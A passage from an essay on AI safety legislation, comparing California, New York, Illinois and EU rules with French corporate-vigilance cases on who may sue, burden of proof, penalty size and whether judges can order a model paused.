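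California already has a compromise in Proposition 65, which requires warnings about toxic chemicals. A private claimant must notify the state and local prosecutors, and can sue after 60 days if none of them has taken up the case. A similar rule for AI frameworks could have let The Midas Project take its dispute with OpenAI to a judge.

People who can sue may still lose for lack of evidence. In the Yves Rocher case, workers lost the claims that no inspector or auditor had already investigated, and a person harmed by an AI model may have even less evidence to show a judge. The first backers of the French bill wanted companies to prove their innocence. That would help victims most, but a careful developer could have to pay damages because it couldn't reconstruct what happened.

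A narrower rule would make the developer prove only what it alone can know, such as which tests it ran, what they found and whether its monitoring was working when the injury occurred. The claimant would still have to prove the injury and show that the model was involved. California's SB 53 already shifts the burden in a similar way for safety staff who complain of retaliation, but not for victims.

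### A lawsuit can outlast many models

The climate case against TotalEnergies took seven years to reach judgment. A developer that replaced its main model every six months would go through fourteen models in that time. The three months' notice required in France would last half as long as each model was in use. By the time of the ruling, the developer could truthfully say that nobody used the disputed model any more.

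The law could prevent much of this by basing claims on the developer's practices rather than on one model. A complaint about weak monitoring would then continue if the developer released a new model under the same monitoring. One formal notice should also cover later versions of a plan until the company fixes the fault, which would avoid the argument that defeated the Uganda cases.

Immediate dangers need a faster route. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let a court issue a restraining order or an injunction against a violation that posed an imminent threat to public safety, as Weil explained. But a judge who rules quickly hears less evidence and is more likely to be wrong. Even an urgent procedure can be slow. The claimants in the Uganda cases used one and still waited more than three years.

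Authorities can learn about incidents much sooner. According to CSIS, the EU's Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so claimants can't use those requests to get the reports and act on them.

### How much should a breach cost?

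A hypothetical developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and spent $1 billion, not counting salaries, on training a model. SB 53 caps the penalty for a violation at $1 million, which is 0.002% of the developer's revenue. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the training cost ($100 million) for a first violation and up to 30% ($300 million) for later ones. The EU can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue ($1.5 billion).

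Weil objected that training costs are easy to measure but are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and wanted penalties to depend on the risk. Revenue has the same weakness, but a court can look it up, whereas the parties could argue for years about the probability of a disaster. Revenue also gives some idea of what a company stands to gain by hurrying.

In France, the Constitutional Council would not allow large fines for breaching a duty as vague as reasonable vigilance. If lawmakers respond by punishing only precise offences, companies will concentrate on avoiding those offences. It would be better to reserve heavy fines for clear misconduct, such as hiding a test result or skipping a required test, and use injunctions and damages when a plan is not good enough.

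### Can a judge order a pause?

French judges won't choose a company's safety measures, and American lawmakers have also become more cautious. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this requirement. The European Commission, however, can restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

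Judges have good reasons to hesitate before prescribing a particular test or filter. They could easily pick the wrong one, and research might make it obsolete before the developer had adopted it. But an order to improve a document is a weak response to a danger that might kill thousands of people.

A conditional pause would avoid some of this difficulty. The judge would bar the developer from using a model for a particular purpose, such as unsupervised cybersecurity work, until the developer had corrected a specific fault. The developer would still choose how to correct it. Delay would also cost the developer money, whereas La Poste and TotalEnergies could keep operating as before while they rewrote their plans.

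Such an order could do great damage if the judge were wrong, so a statute should reserve it for grave risks and require strong evidence, for instance from an evaluator inside the company. The order would at least be feasible. Cotra notes that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) to improve safety.

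The table shows which of these choices lawmakers have already made in SB 53, RAISE, the Illinois act and the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice.

| Design choice | AI laws that have made it |
|---|---|
| Plan must cover set topics | All four |
| Safeguards must be adequate, not just followed | EU |
| Full plan goes to an authority in confidence | EU, for developers that signed the Code |
| Compulsory outside check | Illinois, from 2028; EU Code, with exceptions |
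| Evaluators inside the company | None; voluntary agreements only |
| Protection for staff who report dangers | SB 53, Illinois and EU |
| Outsiders can sue over the plan | None of the states; perhaps consumer groups in the EU |
| Developer bears the burden of proof | SB 53, only in retaliation cases |
| Maximum penalty rises with revenue | EU |
| Power to restrict or withdraw a model | EU, through the Commission |
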